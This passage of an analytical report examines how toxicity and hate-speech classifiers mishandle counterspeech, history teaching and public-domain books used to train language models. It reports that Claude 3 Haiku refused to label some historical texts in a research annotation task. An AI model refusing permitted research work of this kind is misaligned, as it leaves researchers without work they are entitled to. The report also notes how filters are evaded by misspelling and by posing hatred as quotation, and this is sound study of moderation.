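That 40% figure is invented because there appears to be no published measurement of toxicity scores for encyclopaedia articles about race science, slavery or genocide. The large studies of Wikipedia deal with comments. *Toxic comments reduce the activity of volunteer editors on Wikipedia* (2023), for instance, applied Perspective to comments from six language editions, including 37.3 million in English. It examined how abuse affects editors and did not score the articles they wrote.

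The nearest evidence on Wikipedia articles comes from Dixon and colleagues, who assumed that passages from them were non-toxic and had 1,000 labelled to check. Raters agreed for 99.5% of the passages, all but about five. This is evidence against any general claim that raters find encyclopaedic text toxic.

The result is weaker evidence about the history of atrocities, because Dixon and colleagues did not choose the passages for that subject and do not say who labelled them. If 20 of the 1,000 had described slavery or genocide and raters had misread a quarter of those, the total would also have been five. The labels came from people, so they do not show how Perspective would have scored the passages.

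Two other papers give reason to expect problems with automated scores. *Critical Perspectives* (2023), a benchmark of Perspective's weaknesses, includes a category for true statements. *Toxicity of the Commons* (2024) found that existing classifiers gave scores of about 0.99 to harmless old texts. Neither paper establishes an error rate for modern encyclopaedia articles, which use current English and usually attribute the opinions they report.

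Wikipedia's own tools instead assess whether an edit damages an article. ClueBot NG, a program that volunteers have run since 2010, automatically undoes changes that look like vandalism. ORES, a scoring service that the Wikimedia Foundation introduced in 2015, estimated the chances that an edit was damaging and that its author meant well. Experienced editors supplied many of its labels. The Foundation has since moved to models that predict whether other editors will undo a change.

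These tools compare an article before and after an edit, which can reveal damage that a toxicity score would miss. If somebody deleted the last sentence of the skull paragraph, the edit would add no insult, but readers would no longer learn that anthropologists had rejected the ranking. An edit-scoring tool can at least take the deletion into account. These tools can also mistake a good edit for damage. ORES used counts of offensive words as one of its signals, so it might have rated an edit that added an accurate quotation from a slave trader as more likely to be vandalism. Neither tool gives a toxicity score, so their records cannot replace the missing measurement.

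### The closure of Perspective

Researchers can use Perspective to score a set of historical articles only until 31 December 2026, the last day of service according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. Jigsaw offers no direct help with moving to another tool. It stopped taking new access requests in February 2026, so only people who already had access can still do so.

Hartmann and colleagues have published Perspective's scores for 5.9 million text snippets from 77 datasets so that others can keep studying the classifier. The release includes identifiers instead of the texts, which users must get from the original datasets. Those datasets were made for research on toxicity and hate speech, so they probably contain few encyclopaedia articles. After the closure, nobody outside Jigsaw will be able to test whether changing "Negro" to "African" in the skull paragraph lowers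 its score.

Hartmann and colleagues want any successor to Perspective API to accept information about the speaker, the target and the preceding text, and to let researchers cite a fixed version. They caution that Perspective's failures are well known partly because Jigsaw published so much about it, and that closed competitors may be no better.

Some newer classifiers, such as Llama Guard and ShieldGemma, take a written policy along with the text. A museum could write a policy that exempts quotations and accounts of past racism, which Perspective's fixed definition did not allow. Whoever writes the policy decides what counts as toxic, and Hartmann and colleagues note that developers track changes to such instructions no more carefully than they did with the old models. A test on historical articles would need to record the policy's exact wording and include real racist propaganda presented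 as history, to check whether the exemption lets it through.

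## Teaching and counterspeech blocked for the words they quote

Twitch, a live video platform, allows some words that would otherwise break its rules when people use them "in an empowering way" and the intent is clear. In *Silencing Empowerment, Allowing Bigotry*, Shukla, Chong and colleagues (2025) tested whether AutoMod, the program that screens Twitch's live chat, follows this exception.

### The test of Twitch's AutoMod

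The researchers set up streams that nobody else would see. One automated account posted messages in the chat, a second recorded the messages that appeared, and a third received notice of those AutoMod held back. Twitch kept banning the accounts, so the team created about 30. They sent more than 107,000 comments from four datasets, with AutoMod's filters for disability, misogyny, race and religion, and sexuality and gender at the strictest setting.

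| Dataset | Contents | Hateful messages blocked | Harmless messages blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| SBIC | Social media posts | 19% | 9% |
| DynaHate | Texts that people wrote to fool classifiers | 41% | 41% |
| ToxiGen | Machine-written statements about minority groups | 7% | 2% |
| Implicit Hate Corpus | Tweets, with the hateful ones mostly veiled | 6% | 3% |
| All four | | 22% | 16% |

The paper's summary says that up to 94% of hateful messages got through, a figure from the Implicit Hate Corpus. That corpus was a hard test because it was a collection of veiled hatred. The DynaHate result is worse in one respect, because AutoMod blocked the same share of hateful and harmless messages there and so did not distinguish between them.

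Swearing explains much of this. About 73% of the harmless DynaHate messages that AutoMod blocked contained profanity, while about 90% of the hateful messages it missed contained none. To test the effect of slurs directly, Shukla and colleagues took 110 offensive SBIC posts that AutoMod had let through and replaced the group names with slurs for those groups. AutoMod then blocked all 110.

For the opposite test, the researchers picked 20 sensitive phrases from SBIC that were not slurs and asked the language model GPT-4o to write ten educational, empowering or neutral sentences around each. One sentence said that all LGBTQ people should live freely, and another called ISIS a terrorist organisation and urged people to learn about its dangers. AutoMod blocked 89.5% of the sentences at its middle setting, "Some Filtering", and 98.5% at "Maximum Filtering".

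These percentages show that AutoMod was not applying Twitch's exception, but they do not measure how often Twitch blocks teachers. The researchers deliberately chose sensitive phrases, and ten sentences built on one phrase will tend to pass or fail together. The sentences were harmless by design and AutoMod made the decision alone, so no human rater misread them.

Stricter settings mostly added false positives. Moving from "Some Filtering" to "Maximum Filtering" raised the share of hateful tweets caught in the Implicit Hate Corpus from 6.3% to 6.4%, but it added nine percentage points to the share of harmless sentences blocked. The filter is also easy to evade by altering a word's spelling, so it is more likely to block a teacher who spells an insult correctly than a harasser who disguises it. AutoMod blocked 22% of the sentences when the sensitive word had a space inside it, and 4% when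 asterisks replaced some of its letters.

### Replies that repeat the claim they reject

People who argue against hatred online often have to repeat it in their replies, which researchers call counterspeech. Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech*, collected 1,826 pairs of a hateful or false statement and a reply to it. In one pair, the statement is that Jews are born greedy, and the reply explains that this charge "arises from medieval stereotypes" and has nothing to do with how Jews handle money.

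The researchers first asked language models whether each text used the harmful language or only mentioned it. GPT-4 mistook 20% of the replies to hate speech for uses and 4% of the hateful statements for mentions. They then asked whether each text was hate speech, which is what a moderation system has to decide. GPT-4 flagged 8.9% of the replies and missed 20% of the hateful statements. This test was small, and the 8.9% was only eight of about 90 replies. Perspective's toxicity score did worse, flagging 20% of the replies and missing 37% of the hateful statements. On a larger set about COVID-19 vaccines, GPT-4 labelled 10.2% of the corrections as misinformation.

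Confusing use with mention seems to be part of the cause. Across both subjects, GPT-4 wrongly flagged 15.8% of the replies it had mistaken for uses, but only 4.5% of those it had recognised as mentions. But some replies may have been hard to understand, which would produce both errors.

Two of the findings suggest problems for historical writing. GPT-4 flagged replies to hate speech more often when they contained quotation marks (two of seven) than when they did not (six of 83), although the marks ought to help. Seven replies are very few, but the vaccine corrections showed the same pattern (25% with quotation marks, 9.8% without). Gligorić and colleagues suggest that people quote word for word when the language is especially severe, so the quoted words, rather than the punctuation, may cause the flagging.

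The models were also better at recognising vaccine corrections that used strong words such as "lies" and "fake". Encyclopaedia writers avoid such words, so a model that relies on them will have more trouble with the skull paragraph than with an angry reply.

GPT-4's errors also depended on the group the reply defended. It flagged 12.2% of replies about Jewish people and 9.1% of those about people of colour, but 1.2% of those about women.

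### What explaining the distinction achieved

Gligorić and colleagues then rewrote the prompt to define use and mention, give examples of both, tell GPT-4 that mentioning hateful language does not make a text hateful, and ask it to reason step by step. The share of replies that GPT-4 wrongly flagged as hate speech fell from 8.9% to 1.6%. The instruction alone reduced it to 5.4%, and the examples alone to 5.0%. For vaccine corrections, the full prompt reduced the error rate from 10.2% to 4.2%.

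With the new prompt, GPT-4 caught slightly fewer of the hateful statements, 77.6% instead of 80%. Per hundred texts of each kind, it wrongly flagged about 7.3 fewer replies but missed about 2.4 more hateful statements. If hateful statements outnumber such replies by more than three to one, the prompt adds more errors than it removes. A platform might still want the prompt if it thinks silencing someone who answers a hateful statement is worse than missing another one.

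Every mention in the test came from someone who sincerely opposed the claim, so the results do not show how the new prompt would handle a person who quotes a claim to spread it.

### Newer models and the two kinds of error

In 2025, hate speech detection systems still disagreed about slurs in neutral or positive sentences. Annenberg School for Communication's *AI Platforms Are Inconsistent in Detecting Hate Speech* describes a study by Neil Fasching and Yphtach Lelkes, who ran 1.3 million template sentences through seven systems. A minority of the sentences were neutral or positive, such as "All [slur] are great people". Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Mistral's moderation service treated the slur as harmful regardless of context, while the other systems seemed to give more weight to the whole sentence.

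The newest models do much better on short sentences written to test the distinction. In *To Jev or Not?*, Paschalides, Pallis and Dikaiakos (2026) tested GPT-6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna on the 3,728 texts of HateCheck, a set of constructed cases that includes counterspeech. Sol scored 0.976 and Luna 0.974 on macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for hateful and harmless texts. Sol's score corresponds to roughly 80 mistakes. HateCheck also covers threats, negation and other matters, so the overall score does not show how many of those mistakes involved counterspeech. The models may also have seen these texts during training.

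For *Used, Mentioned, or Condemned?*, Yadav and Bhardwaj (2026) wrote pairs of sentences in Hinglish, a mixture of Hindi and English. Both sentences in a pair contain the same slur, but only one condemns it. The best simple classifier got about one pair in five wrong, always by failing to flag the sentence labelled misogynistic. A frontier language model got every pair right.

That perfect score does not show that a model can tell abuse from a report of abuse. In the paper's main example, the sentence labelled misogynistic translates as "She was called" followed by the slur. The Hindi does not identify who used the slur, so the speaker may be boasting of an insult or reporting one. A model that always flags the sentence gets a perfect score, but it would also flag a woman's friend telling others what had happened.

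Paschalides and colleagues also tested the models on HateXplain, a set of real posts from Twitter and Gab, a social network with little moderation, and the models still made many mistakes. Luna caught 94% of the hateful posts, but only 49% of the posts it flagged were hateful. The test had 594 hateful posts and 1,330 others, so Luna flagged about 44% of the others. Sol flagged about 20% of them and missed 22% of the hateful posts. Raters had called many of the others offensive but not hateful, so these mistakes are largely about the distinction between offensive and hateful posts and are weak evidence about how the models handle quotation.

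Becker, Jongen and colleagues (2026) found a similar imbalance in *HateBench in the Era of Safer LLMs* when they used GPT-5-mini in place of human raters. On machine-written texts that people had already labelled, the model classified 748 harmless texts as hateful and 270 hateful texts as harmless.

An earlier audit, *Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025), tested five commercial services in 2024 and concluded that they flagged too much counterspeech and missed too much veiled hatred. The table shows some of its results alongside those of the other studies.

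| System | Texts | Harmless texts flagged | Hateful texts missed | Study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoMod, strictest setting | Four datasets | 16% | 78% | Shukla and colleagues |
| Google Natural Language | Civil Comments | 58% | 2% | Hartmann and colleagues (2025) |
| Perspective | Civil Comments | 3% | 21% | Hartmann and colleagues (2025) |
| Perspective | ToxiGen | 1% | 75% | Hartmann and colleagues (2025) |
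| GPT-4, ordinary prompt | Hateful statements and replies | 9% | 20% | Gligorić and colleagues |
| GPT-4, distinction explained | Hateful statements and replies | 2% | 22% | Gligorić and colleagues |
| GPT-5-mini | Machine-written texts | 18% | 7% | Becker and colleagues |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | HateXplain | 44% | 6% | Paschalides and colleagues |
| GPT-6 Sol | HateXplain | 20% | 22% | Paschalides and colleagues |

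(The percentages for GPT-5-mini, and those for harmless texts flagged by Luna and Sol, follow from other figures in the papers.)

The rows can't be used to rank the systems because the texts differ so much. When two systems were tested on the same texts, the one that missed less hatred usually flagged more harmless text. Google's service missed almost no hateful comments in Civil Comments but flagged more than half of the harmless ones. On ToxiGen, Perspective flagged very little harmless text but missed three quarters of the hatred.

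An audit that measures only one kind of error can mislead. In *Identity-related Speech Suppression in Generative AI Content Moderation*, Proebsting, Anigboro and colleagues (2025) deliberately counted only harmless texts that five services flagged, so a service that flagged nothing would have had a perfect result. The findings are still useful warnings. Harmless texts about most identity groups were more likely to be flagged than other harmless texts, and the reasons varied. The services tended to flag texts about disability as self-harm and texts about non-Christian religions as hate.

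The newest models have thus mostly stopped confusing use with mention in short sentences that clearly state the writer's position. None of these studies tested them on several paragraphs of history in which that position emerges gradually. Older systems also remain in use, and even a good model can be inconsistent on difficult texts. In *Jagged Judges* (2026), nine frontier models changed between 2% and 9% of their verdicts on such texts when asked again with no new information.

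### Quotation as cover

A platform could reduce false positives by exempting every text that mentions hateful language without using it, but people who want to spread such language would soon exploit the exemption. The invented post below is an example.

Some posts present a hateful claim as a history lesson. For example, a post might say that anatomists in 1840 measured hundreds of skulls and "proved that some races cannot govern themselves," then add, "I am only quoting the science of the time." Skull measurements proved nothing of the kind, and the post endorses the claim by suggesting that schools stopped teaching it in order to hide it. A teacher might quote the same sentence to explain why it is false and how such claims were used to defend slavery. A filter that matches only the quoted words would block both, and raters who don't know the history may label both as hateful.

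The post attributes both claims to the anatomists, contains no slur and says that it is quoting. A system that exempted all mention would let it through, along with the skull paragraph. Gligorić and colleagues acknowledge that a speaker can use mention to hide their real intention, and that some people use counterspeech to harass political opponents. AutoMod has a cruder version of this problem, because streamers can tell it to allow particular phrases, and Shukla and colleagues warn that people could then use those phrases for abuse without being blocked.

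A test on reclaimed slurs gives some idea of what a broad exemption costs. Chance and Chang (2026), in *Policy Over Purpose*, ran 300 posts containing one of three slurs through eight language-model systems, including GPT-4o, and compared the results with labels from members of the communities concerned. Agreement was close to chance, and one system, WildGuard, flagged every reclaimed use. (Its developers built it to screen requests to chatbots, so posts were an unfamiliar kind of text.)

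The researchers then added a sentence to the hate speech policy of ShieldGemma, a moderation model from Google, saying that reclaimed language did not break the rules. The model's estimated likelihood that a post broke the policy fell by an average of 0.13 for reclaimed uses and 0.06 for derogatory ones, which the new sentence did not cover. Part of the improvement on reclaimed uses therefore came from the model becoming more lenient overall. People who reclaim a slur use it themselves rather than quote it, so an exemption for quotations might work better or worse.

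### What a moderator could check

The skull paragraph and the invented post both attribute much the same claim to anatomists, so a moderator needs to look at how each writer uses the claim.

| Check | Skull paragraph | Invented post |
|---|---|---|
| Which verb introduces the claim? | "Concluded" leaves open whether the anatomists were right | "Found" and "proved" treat the claim as true |
| What does the text say about the evidence? | It explains why later anthropologists abandoned the ranking | It omits the rejection and hints that schools are hiding the truth |
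| Does the claim reach into the present? | It stays in a past dispute | It invites readers to believe the claim today |
| What is left if a neutral description replaces the quoted claim? | An account of how race science worked and who used it | Little more than a suggestion that the claim is true |

No single check is enough. Honest writers sometimes use "found" loosely, and a propagandist can easily learn to write "claimed". Anyone can add "I am only quoting", so that statement should count for little. A moderator also shouldn't require the writer to condemn the claim, because a neutral encyclopaedia article would then fail.

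The check on evidence is probably the hardest to cheat, because a propagandist who properly explained why scientists rejected the ranking would undermine their own post. It is also the check that requires historical knowledge, because the moderator has to notice what the post leaves out. If the claim comes with a source, the moderator can check whether the quotation is accurate and read it in context. The writer's other posts may also help, because someone who quotes a dozen racist authorities and none of their critics is probably not teaching history.

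Guidelines also need to specify how raters should treat quotation. Paschalides and colleagues compared the definitions behind four hate speech datasets. DynaHate's definition excludes reporting or rejecting hatred, and HateCheck's excludes counterspeech, but a third dataset's definition does not address the writer's stance. Two raters following different datasets' guidelines could therefore label the same museum text differently.

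Giving the checks to a model as separate questions may not make it more accurate. Paschalides and colleagues tried this with ten models on three datasets, using questions such as whether a text targets a group and whether it is abusive. Splitting the decision improved the results in six of 30 comparisons and worsened them in 11. The share of hateful texts in DynaHate that one small model, Laya, detected fell from 55% to 28% with separate questions, most often because it labeled the abuse unintentional. A bare question about intent would presumably also help the author of the invented post.

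Separate answers are still useful when a person reviews the decision. *xList-Hate* (2026), which also proposes a checklist, notes that language models often disagree markedly about the same content. A teacher whose lesson was removed can do little except protest if the only explanation is a verdict of "hateful". If the record shows that the system mistook the anatomists' claim for the teacher's own, the teacher can point to the word "concluded" and ask a person to reread the sentence.

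## Filtering public-domain books and newspapers for toxicity

Developers who want to train a language model without risking a copyright claim can use old books and newspapers. *Common Corpus* (Langlais, Chizhov and colleagues, 2025) combines such texts with government documents, scientific papers and openly licensed computer code, for a total of about two trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). Many of its books and newspapers date from the 18th and 19th centuries, when respectable writers expressed racist and sexist views that a model could learn to repeat.

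*Toxicity of the Commons*, by Catherine Arnett and colleagues at PleIAs, the French company behind the collection, describes a filter for this material. The researchers argue that anyone who releases a downloadable model must deal with harmful text before training, because users can easily undo safeguards added later. But digitised historical text is scarcer than web text, so they did not want to discard every suspicious page.

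### Old text and a classifier trained on the web

The researchers first tried an existing classifier trained on modern web text. It gave a toxicity score of 0.99 to both a passage from Deuteronomy that forbids eating animals found dead and a newspaper report about a drunken man who killed his mother with a razor. It gave a score of 0.97 to a French transcription of the inscription on a church bell from 1753.

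Arnett and colleagues blame the high toxicity scores on archaic language, capital letters, scanning errors and words associated with violence. One high-scoring text contained advice on discipline ("Men will fear, hate and strike, or love, respect and obey"), an advertisement for baking powder and a notice comparing the number of census takers to the standing army.

These explanations are plausible, but the researchers did not test them separately. They could have rescored the bell inscription in lower case, or the Deuteronomy passage in modern English. That passage also allows believers to sell foreigners the meat they may not eat, so the word "alien" may have raised its score, rather than "thou". The examples come from the highest-scoring texts, so they do not show how often the classifier made such mistakes.

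Separate evidence suggests that old prose is unfamiliar to modern language models. In *Institutional Books — Enriched Text*, Lowry-Duda, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2026) measured how well a small model could predict the text of 983,003 volumes from Harvard Library. They used bits per byte, which is −log₂(*P*)/*n*, where *P* is the probability the model assigns to a text and *n* is the text's length in bytes (roughly, characters in English). The median fell from about 2.5 for 17th-century volumes to 1.4 for the mid-19th century and 1.0 for the mid-20th. A score of 2.5 means the model assigns each byte a typical probability of about 0.18, compared with 0.5 for a score of 1.0.

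Scanning errors are more common in older books and also make text harder to predict, so these figures do not separate the effect of scanning errors from that of a book's age. They do show that treating unpredictable text as rubbish is risky. A developer who discarded every paragraph above 2 bits per byte would lose most of a typical 17th-century book but far less of one from the 1950s.

A blocklist like the one used to filter C4 would also remove harmless text from public-domain books and newspapers. In one newspaper collection, Arnett and colleagues found that "bitch" always referred to a female dog or other animal.

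### The scale and the people who tested it

The researchers built their own classifier, Celadon, which scores a text separately for discrimination by race or origin, gender or sexuality, religion, and ability, and for violence. Each score runs from 0 to 3:

- 0: the text mentions stereotypes or violence objectively, without promoting them.
- 1: it implies a biased belief or makes an implicit suggestion of violence.
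- 2: it clearly expresses a biased belief, but not very aggressively, and does not try to spread it.
- 3: it promotes hatred or the superiority of one group, calls for violence, or describes stereotypes persuasively.

The definition of 0 covers mention, so the skull paragraph should get a 0.

Members of the team scored a few excerpts from American newspapers and used them to write and adjust a prompt for a language model. The paper reports 15 excerpts, but its appendix prints 17. The model then used the prompt to label two million texts in nine languages, so these few English excerpts also guided the labelling of Polish books and Latin texts.

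Some of the human scores don't follow the scale. The writer of one excerpt about the American South after slavery reports that Black people do all the manual work while many white people refuse to work because they consider it degrading. The writer puts a slur in quotation marks to show how those white people talk, and complains that Black workers cannot support "lazy whites who affect superiority over them". The raters explained that the text describes the situation objectively and seems critical of it. They still gave it a 2 for racial bias, although their explanation fits a 0, or perhaps a 1 for the remark about lazy whites.

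Another excerpt recommends skipping and toe-touching to women who want to stay slender. It got a 3 for gender bias, the same score as a text that promotes hatred of women. The written explanations for three other excerpts describe the word "Chinaman" as objectionable, but the word does not appear in those excerpts. Someone presumably copied the explanation from an earlier excerpt. All three scored 0, so the mistake did no direct harm, but it suggests that nobody checked the reference labels very carefully.

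These raters were researchers studying toxicity in historical text, not hurried crowd workers. They had agreed to ignore slurs when scoring, so the quoted slur probably doesn't explain the score of 2.

### Three language models as raters

Arnett and colleagues compared GPT-3.5, Claude 3 Haiku and Llama 3.1. Claude refused to label some texts and often gave a 3 where people had given a lower score. GPT-3.5 tended to score below the human raters. The researchers chose Llama because its scores were closest to theirs and because others could download it to repeat the work. Adding labelled examples to the prompt generally raised the scores, even where a higher score was wrong.

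The paper gives detailed results for two texts. For the report about Southern labour, Llama gave a race score of 2, GPT-3.5 a 1 and Claude a 3. Llama's score matched the human label, but GPT-3.5's was closer to what the scale seems to require. Selecting the model that agrees most with human raters can therefore favour one that repeats their mistakes.

The other text reports that four drunken Native American men wrecked a grocery shop in Washington state, and that a shopkeeper's helper and a constable knocked them out. In the comparison, the human scores are 0 for race, 2 for origin and 0 for violence, while Llama's are 3, 3 and 2. The researchers later merged race and origin into one category, which would reduce the disagreement on race to 3 against 2. But the labels they printed for this text also give it a 0 for origin, even though the explanation calls its image of Native Americans "derogatory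 and offensive". The raters may have been too lenient here, and Llama's scores may be more accurate.

### How closely Celadon copies Llama

Llama took 205 minutes to label 100,000 texts on one chip, while Celadon took five. At those rates, 100 million texts would take Llama about 142 days and Celadon about three and a half. The researchers trained Celadon on about 640,000 of Llama's labels and tested it on another 133,000.

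The table shows how often Celadon and Llama agreed. The third column gives the result of scoring every text 0. The fourth averages Celadon's success on texts that Llama scored 0, 1, 2 and 3, so that the rare high scores count as much as the common zeros. The second and fourth columns are the paper's figures, and the others were calculated from its detailed counts.

| Dimension | Celadon agrees with Llama | Agreement if every text got 0 | Average over the four scores | Texts Llama scored 3 that Celadon scored 0 |
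|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race or origin | 95.1% | 92.0% | 73.4% | 21% |
| Gender or sexuality | 95.5% | 93.3% | 71.4% | 11% |
| Religion | 93.1% | 89.9% | 72.9% | 12% |
| Ability | 98.5% | 98.0% | 69.7% | 24% |
| Violence | 79.9% | 62.6% | 74.5% | 4% |

Celadon missed some of the worst texts. It gave a score of 0 to 544 of the 2,565 texts that Llama scored 3 for race. The researchers describe Celadon as a quick way to find texts for Llama to re-evaluate. Llama can then correct false positives, but it won't check a hateful text that Celadon passes on every dimension.

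The reference labels are Llama's own, so a mistake shared with Llama counts as a success, as shared mistakes did in Wulczyn and colleagues' test. The researchers could not afford to pay people to check the labels, and they also wanted to spare people from reading so much abuse.

### What Llama misread

The paper's appendix prints some of Llama's labels with its explanations. The researchers present them as examples of high scores, but several show that Llama misunderstood the text.

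One text demands that the state inspect convents and free any woman who wants to leave and marry. It accuses the "guilty Roman church" of making such women disappear, and warns readers never to trust a priest. Llama scored it 3 for gender bias and explained that it concerned women leaving prison. Its explanation does not mention Catholics, although hostility to them is the main point of the text.

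In another text, about women's suffrage in Utah, Llama flagged the word "Gentile" as discriminatory against non-Mormons. This was the ordinary Mormon word for outsiders, but a reader who did not know that could easily take it for an insult.

To make Jesuits look like murderers, anti-Catholic propagandists invented an oath in which a Jesuit swears to burn, strangle and bury Protestants alive. Llama scored it 3 for violence and listed heretics, Protestants, liberals and women as the targets. The violence score may be right, but the oath was meant to harm Catholics, which a rater would miss without recognising the forgery.

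The oath ends with the sentence "I can't fulfill that request", followed by an offer to help with something else. No newspaper of the period would have printed that, so a language model had evidently altered the text before Llama labelled it. PleIAs used a model called OCRonos to repair scanning errors, and Langlais and colleagues acknowledge that it can rewrite badly damaged text instead of correcting it. Such rewriting may also explain another supposed newspaper text in the appendix, about white supremacist terrorists radicalised online. Llama gave this story a 3 for violence too, although it describes police trying to prevent the attack.

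These examples are too few to give an error rate. Llama 3.1 dates from 2024, and a newer model would probably recognise a convent, but the published dataset still contains the old labels.

### Words that have changed their meaning

Developers train a language model mainly on recent text, then tune it to follow modern moderation rules. Franzese, Benamara and colleagues (2026) argue in *HALTT* that, as a result, if a word is only an insult today, the model tends to treat the word as having always been one. They needed language models to help compile a list of English words with both an insulting and a harmless sense, such as "snowflake", without introducing this error.

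They started with 21,263 entries from nine lists of offensive language. They removed words that had no suitable dictionary entry, or that were too rare or too common in their collections of old newspapers and modern posts, which left 2,503. They then gave a small model the dictionary definitions of each word but hid the word itself, so the model could not rely on its modern associations. The model had to decide whether at least one meaning was offensive and at least one was not.

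This left 522 words. When the researchers also supplied quotations from the dictionary, the model kept nearly all the words (2,427), apparently because it gave the quotations too much weight.

In the next step, the researchers told a model in one prompt to act as a linguist of the early 20th century, and in another to act as a modern computational linguist. They kept the prompts separate so that the modern answer would not influence the historical one. Each persona picked out the words that were hateful in its own period, and a word on only one list had probably changed.

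The answers varied widely, with two runs of the same model sharing only about 20% of their words on average and runs of different models about 5%. The researchers therefore ran two of Google's Gemini 3 models ten times each and combined each model's results. One model produced 48 words and the other 36, with 23 in common. Two random selections of those sizes from 522 words would share only about three (48 × 36/522), so the overlap was not just luck. But two models from the same company may make the same mistakes.

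After checking definitions and examples from both periods, the researchers removed four words, which left 19. They had chosen five of these ("karen", "snowflake", "ratchet", "shill" and "thuggish") in advance to check that no step discarded good examples. Working through more than 21,000 entries therefore gave them 14 new words.

Franzese and colleagues do not establish that a model playing an early linguist knows what that linguist would have known. The model's training is unchanged, and it may only imitate the style. They did not compare the personas with a plain question on words whose history was already settled. All 19 words moved from harmless to insulting, which they attribute to their sources, since old newspapers rarely printed open abuse while the modern collection includes extremist forums.

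The list is still useful for testing filters. "Swine" appears 37,265 times in the old newspapers and 237 times in the modern posts, so a filter that always treated it as an insult would flag many farm reports. But the list doesn't contain "Gentile" or "Negro", and it would not have prevented the misreadings in Llama's labels.

Hiding the word is also harder with whole passages. Arnett and colleagues replaced some slurs and group names with a placeholder in the texts they used to compare models, but Llama still gave the grocery shop report a 3 for race. Other clues remained, including the phrase "red men". A rater who could not tell which people a passage described would also lack information needed to judge it.

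### A race-science tract and a summary of it

In 1851, the physician Samuel Cartwright presented a report on the supposed diseases and physical peculiarities of Black people to Louisiana's medical association. He claimed that nature had made Black people to submit, and that enslaved people who ran away had a mental illness, which he called drapetomania. He advised owners to prevent it by keeping enslaved people submissive and whipping those who became discontented without what he considered good cause.

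A historian might summarise it like this (the wording is invented):

> Cartwright told his colleagues that enslaved people fled because they were ill. He named the illness drapetomania and recommended whipping to prevent it. The diagnosis turned the wish for freedom into a symptom and gave slaveholders a medical excuse for violence they already used.

The scale clearly separates the two texts if the rater reads them correctly. The last column shows what could happen if a rater mistook Cartwright's claims for the historian's own.

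| Dimension | Cartwright's report | Summary, read correctly | Summary, misread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race or origin | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Gender or sexuality | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Religion | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ability | 0 to 2 | 0 | 0 to 2 |
| Violence | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Total | 6 to 8 | 0 | 6 to 8 |

The score for ability is debatable. Cartwright invented an illness to discredit people, which could count as using disability as an insult, but he was not writing about people who were actually ill.

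Arnett and colleagues leave a text alone if its total is at most 3 and no single score is 3. They add a content warning if the total is 4 to 6, or if one score is 3 and the rest are 0. If the total is 7 or more, Llama rewrites the text. Cartwright's report would only get a warning if it scored 0 for ability, but Llama would rewrite it if it scored 1.

Because no dimension can contribute more than 3, a text must score on at least three dimensions to reach 7. A call to exterminate a people could get a 3 for race and a 3 for violence and receive only a warning. A novel with two scores of 2 and three of 1 would reach 7 and be eligible for rewriting. The total measures both how many kinds of prejudice a text contains and how severe they are, so it is a poor guide to which texts are worst.

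The high threshold protects historians from small errors. Arnett and colleagues found that Llama was highly sensitive to almost any description of violence. If it gave the summary a 2 for violence and a 1 for race, the total of 3 would be too low to trigger any action.

Samuel Cartwright's 1851 report, which claimed that enslaved people fled because of a mental illness he called drapetomania, is both racist and historical evidence. Correctly labeling it toxic therefore does not settle whether to delete it from the training data. A summary of the report is trustworthy only because other people can check it against the original. A language model needs to have learned what Cartwright claimed to answer questions about drapetomania, but it should not learn to present his claims as true.

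### Rewriting the worst texts

A developer with plenty of data can simply delete the documents that a classifier scores as most toxic. *Apertus* (2025) describes a Swiss open language model whose developers dropped the highest-scoring 5% of web documents in each of nine languages. This method takes little work and is easy to repeat, but it removes 5% whether or not that many documents are toxic. If only 1% were toxic, at least four in five of the deleted documents would be harmless.

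Rewriting is meant to avoid this waste. Llama is instructed to remove toxic material while keeping the style, tone and content. If it finds nothing toxic, it returns the text unchanged. The model in training still learns from most of the old prose without learning the abuse. The original stays in the library, so rewriting a copy need not destroy any evidence.

Prejudice is often the content of these texts, so removing it can change what they say. The paper's appendix shows a rewritten version of the report on Southern labour. Llama changed "whites" and "blacks" to "wealthy landowners" and "laborers", and "lazy whites" to "idle individuals". The new version no longer describes a racial order. It also makes little sense, because Llama kept the remark that these people would not work even when poverty stared them in the face, although it had made them wealthy.

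Another rewritten text is about John Mercer Langston, a Black politician from Virginia who was contesting the result of an election for Congress. The newspaper predicted that he would never get the seat. It also sneered, using a slur, that the government disposed of Black politicians in ways that pleased white Republicans, such as posting them to Haiti. In Llama's version, the government is "addressing the concerns of African American leaders". Llama also changed an accusation that opponents "stole" votes to one that they "mishandled" them. The House of Representatives gave Langston the seat in 1890, so the accusation was an important part of the story.

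A model trained on these versions would learn that a newspaper of that time wrote "African American" and took a friendly interest in Black leaders' concerns. That may be acceptable if the model only has to write polite letters, but a model that answers questions about history would have learned from false evidence in place of the offensive original.

Neither text qualified for rewriting under the human scores. The Langston text had a 3 for race and zeros elsewhere, which calls for a warning. The labour report had a single 2, which calls for no action. These examples demonstrate the method but do not show how many texts it changed in practice. A developer could reduce the harm by marking every rewritten passage and linking it to the original.

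### Keeping the text with a warning

Lowry-Duda and colleagues, who processed Harvard's Institutional Books collection, prefer to mark and annotate text rather than rewrite or remove it. A notice tells users that the books may contain racism, sexism and colonial attitudes, and that they remain in their original form to preserve context and help research. It adds that catalogue descriptions may also be harmful, since librarians often copied them from the books. *Institutional Newspapers Pipeline* (2026) uses much the same notice for historical newspapers.

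A single notice for the whole collection needs no classifier, so no historian's work would be flagged by mistake. Cartwright's report and the summary would both remain intact. But readers couldn't learn from the notice which of the 983,003 volumes contains a false medical theory, or why the theory is false. The notice also has no effect on a language model if the developer feeds in the books without it.

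Models trained on such material already exist. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) describes one that drew 97.68% of its training text from Institutional Books. The researchers say it may produce offensive content and plan to add warnings and safeguards to future public releases.

*Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) describes models trained on Polish text from before 1918. When the researchers gave a small model the heading "The Jewish question in Galicia", it continued with a hostile stereotype of the period, the Jewish tavern-keeper who spreads drunkenness. Because the heading invited the subject, this one sample shows that the model can reproduce the prejudice, but not how often it would do so unprompted. The researchers argue that suppressing such prejudice would make the model less useful to historians, but they advise against letting the public chat with it without a filter and a clear explanation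 of what it is.

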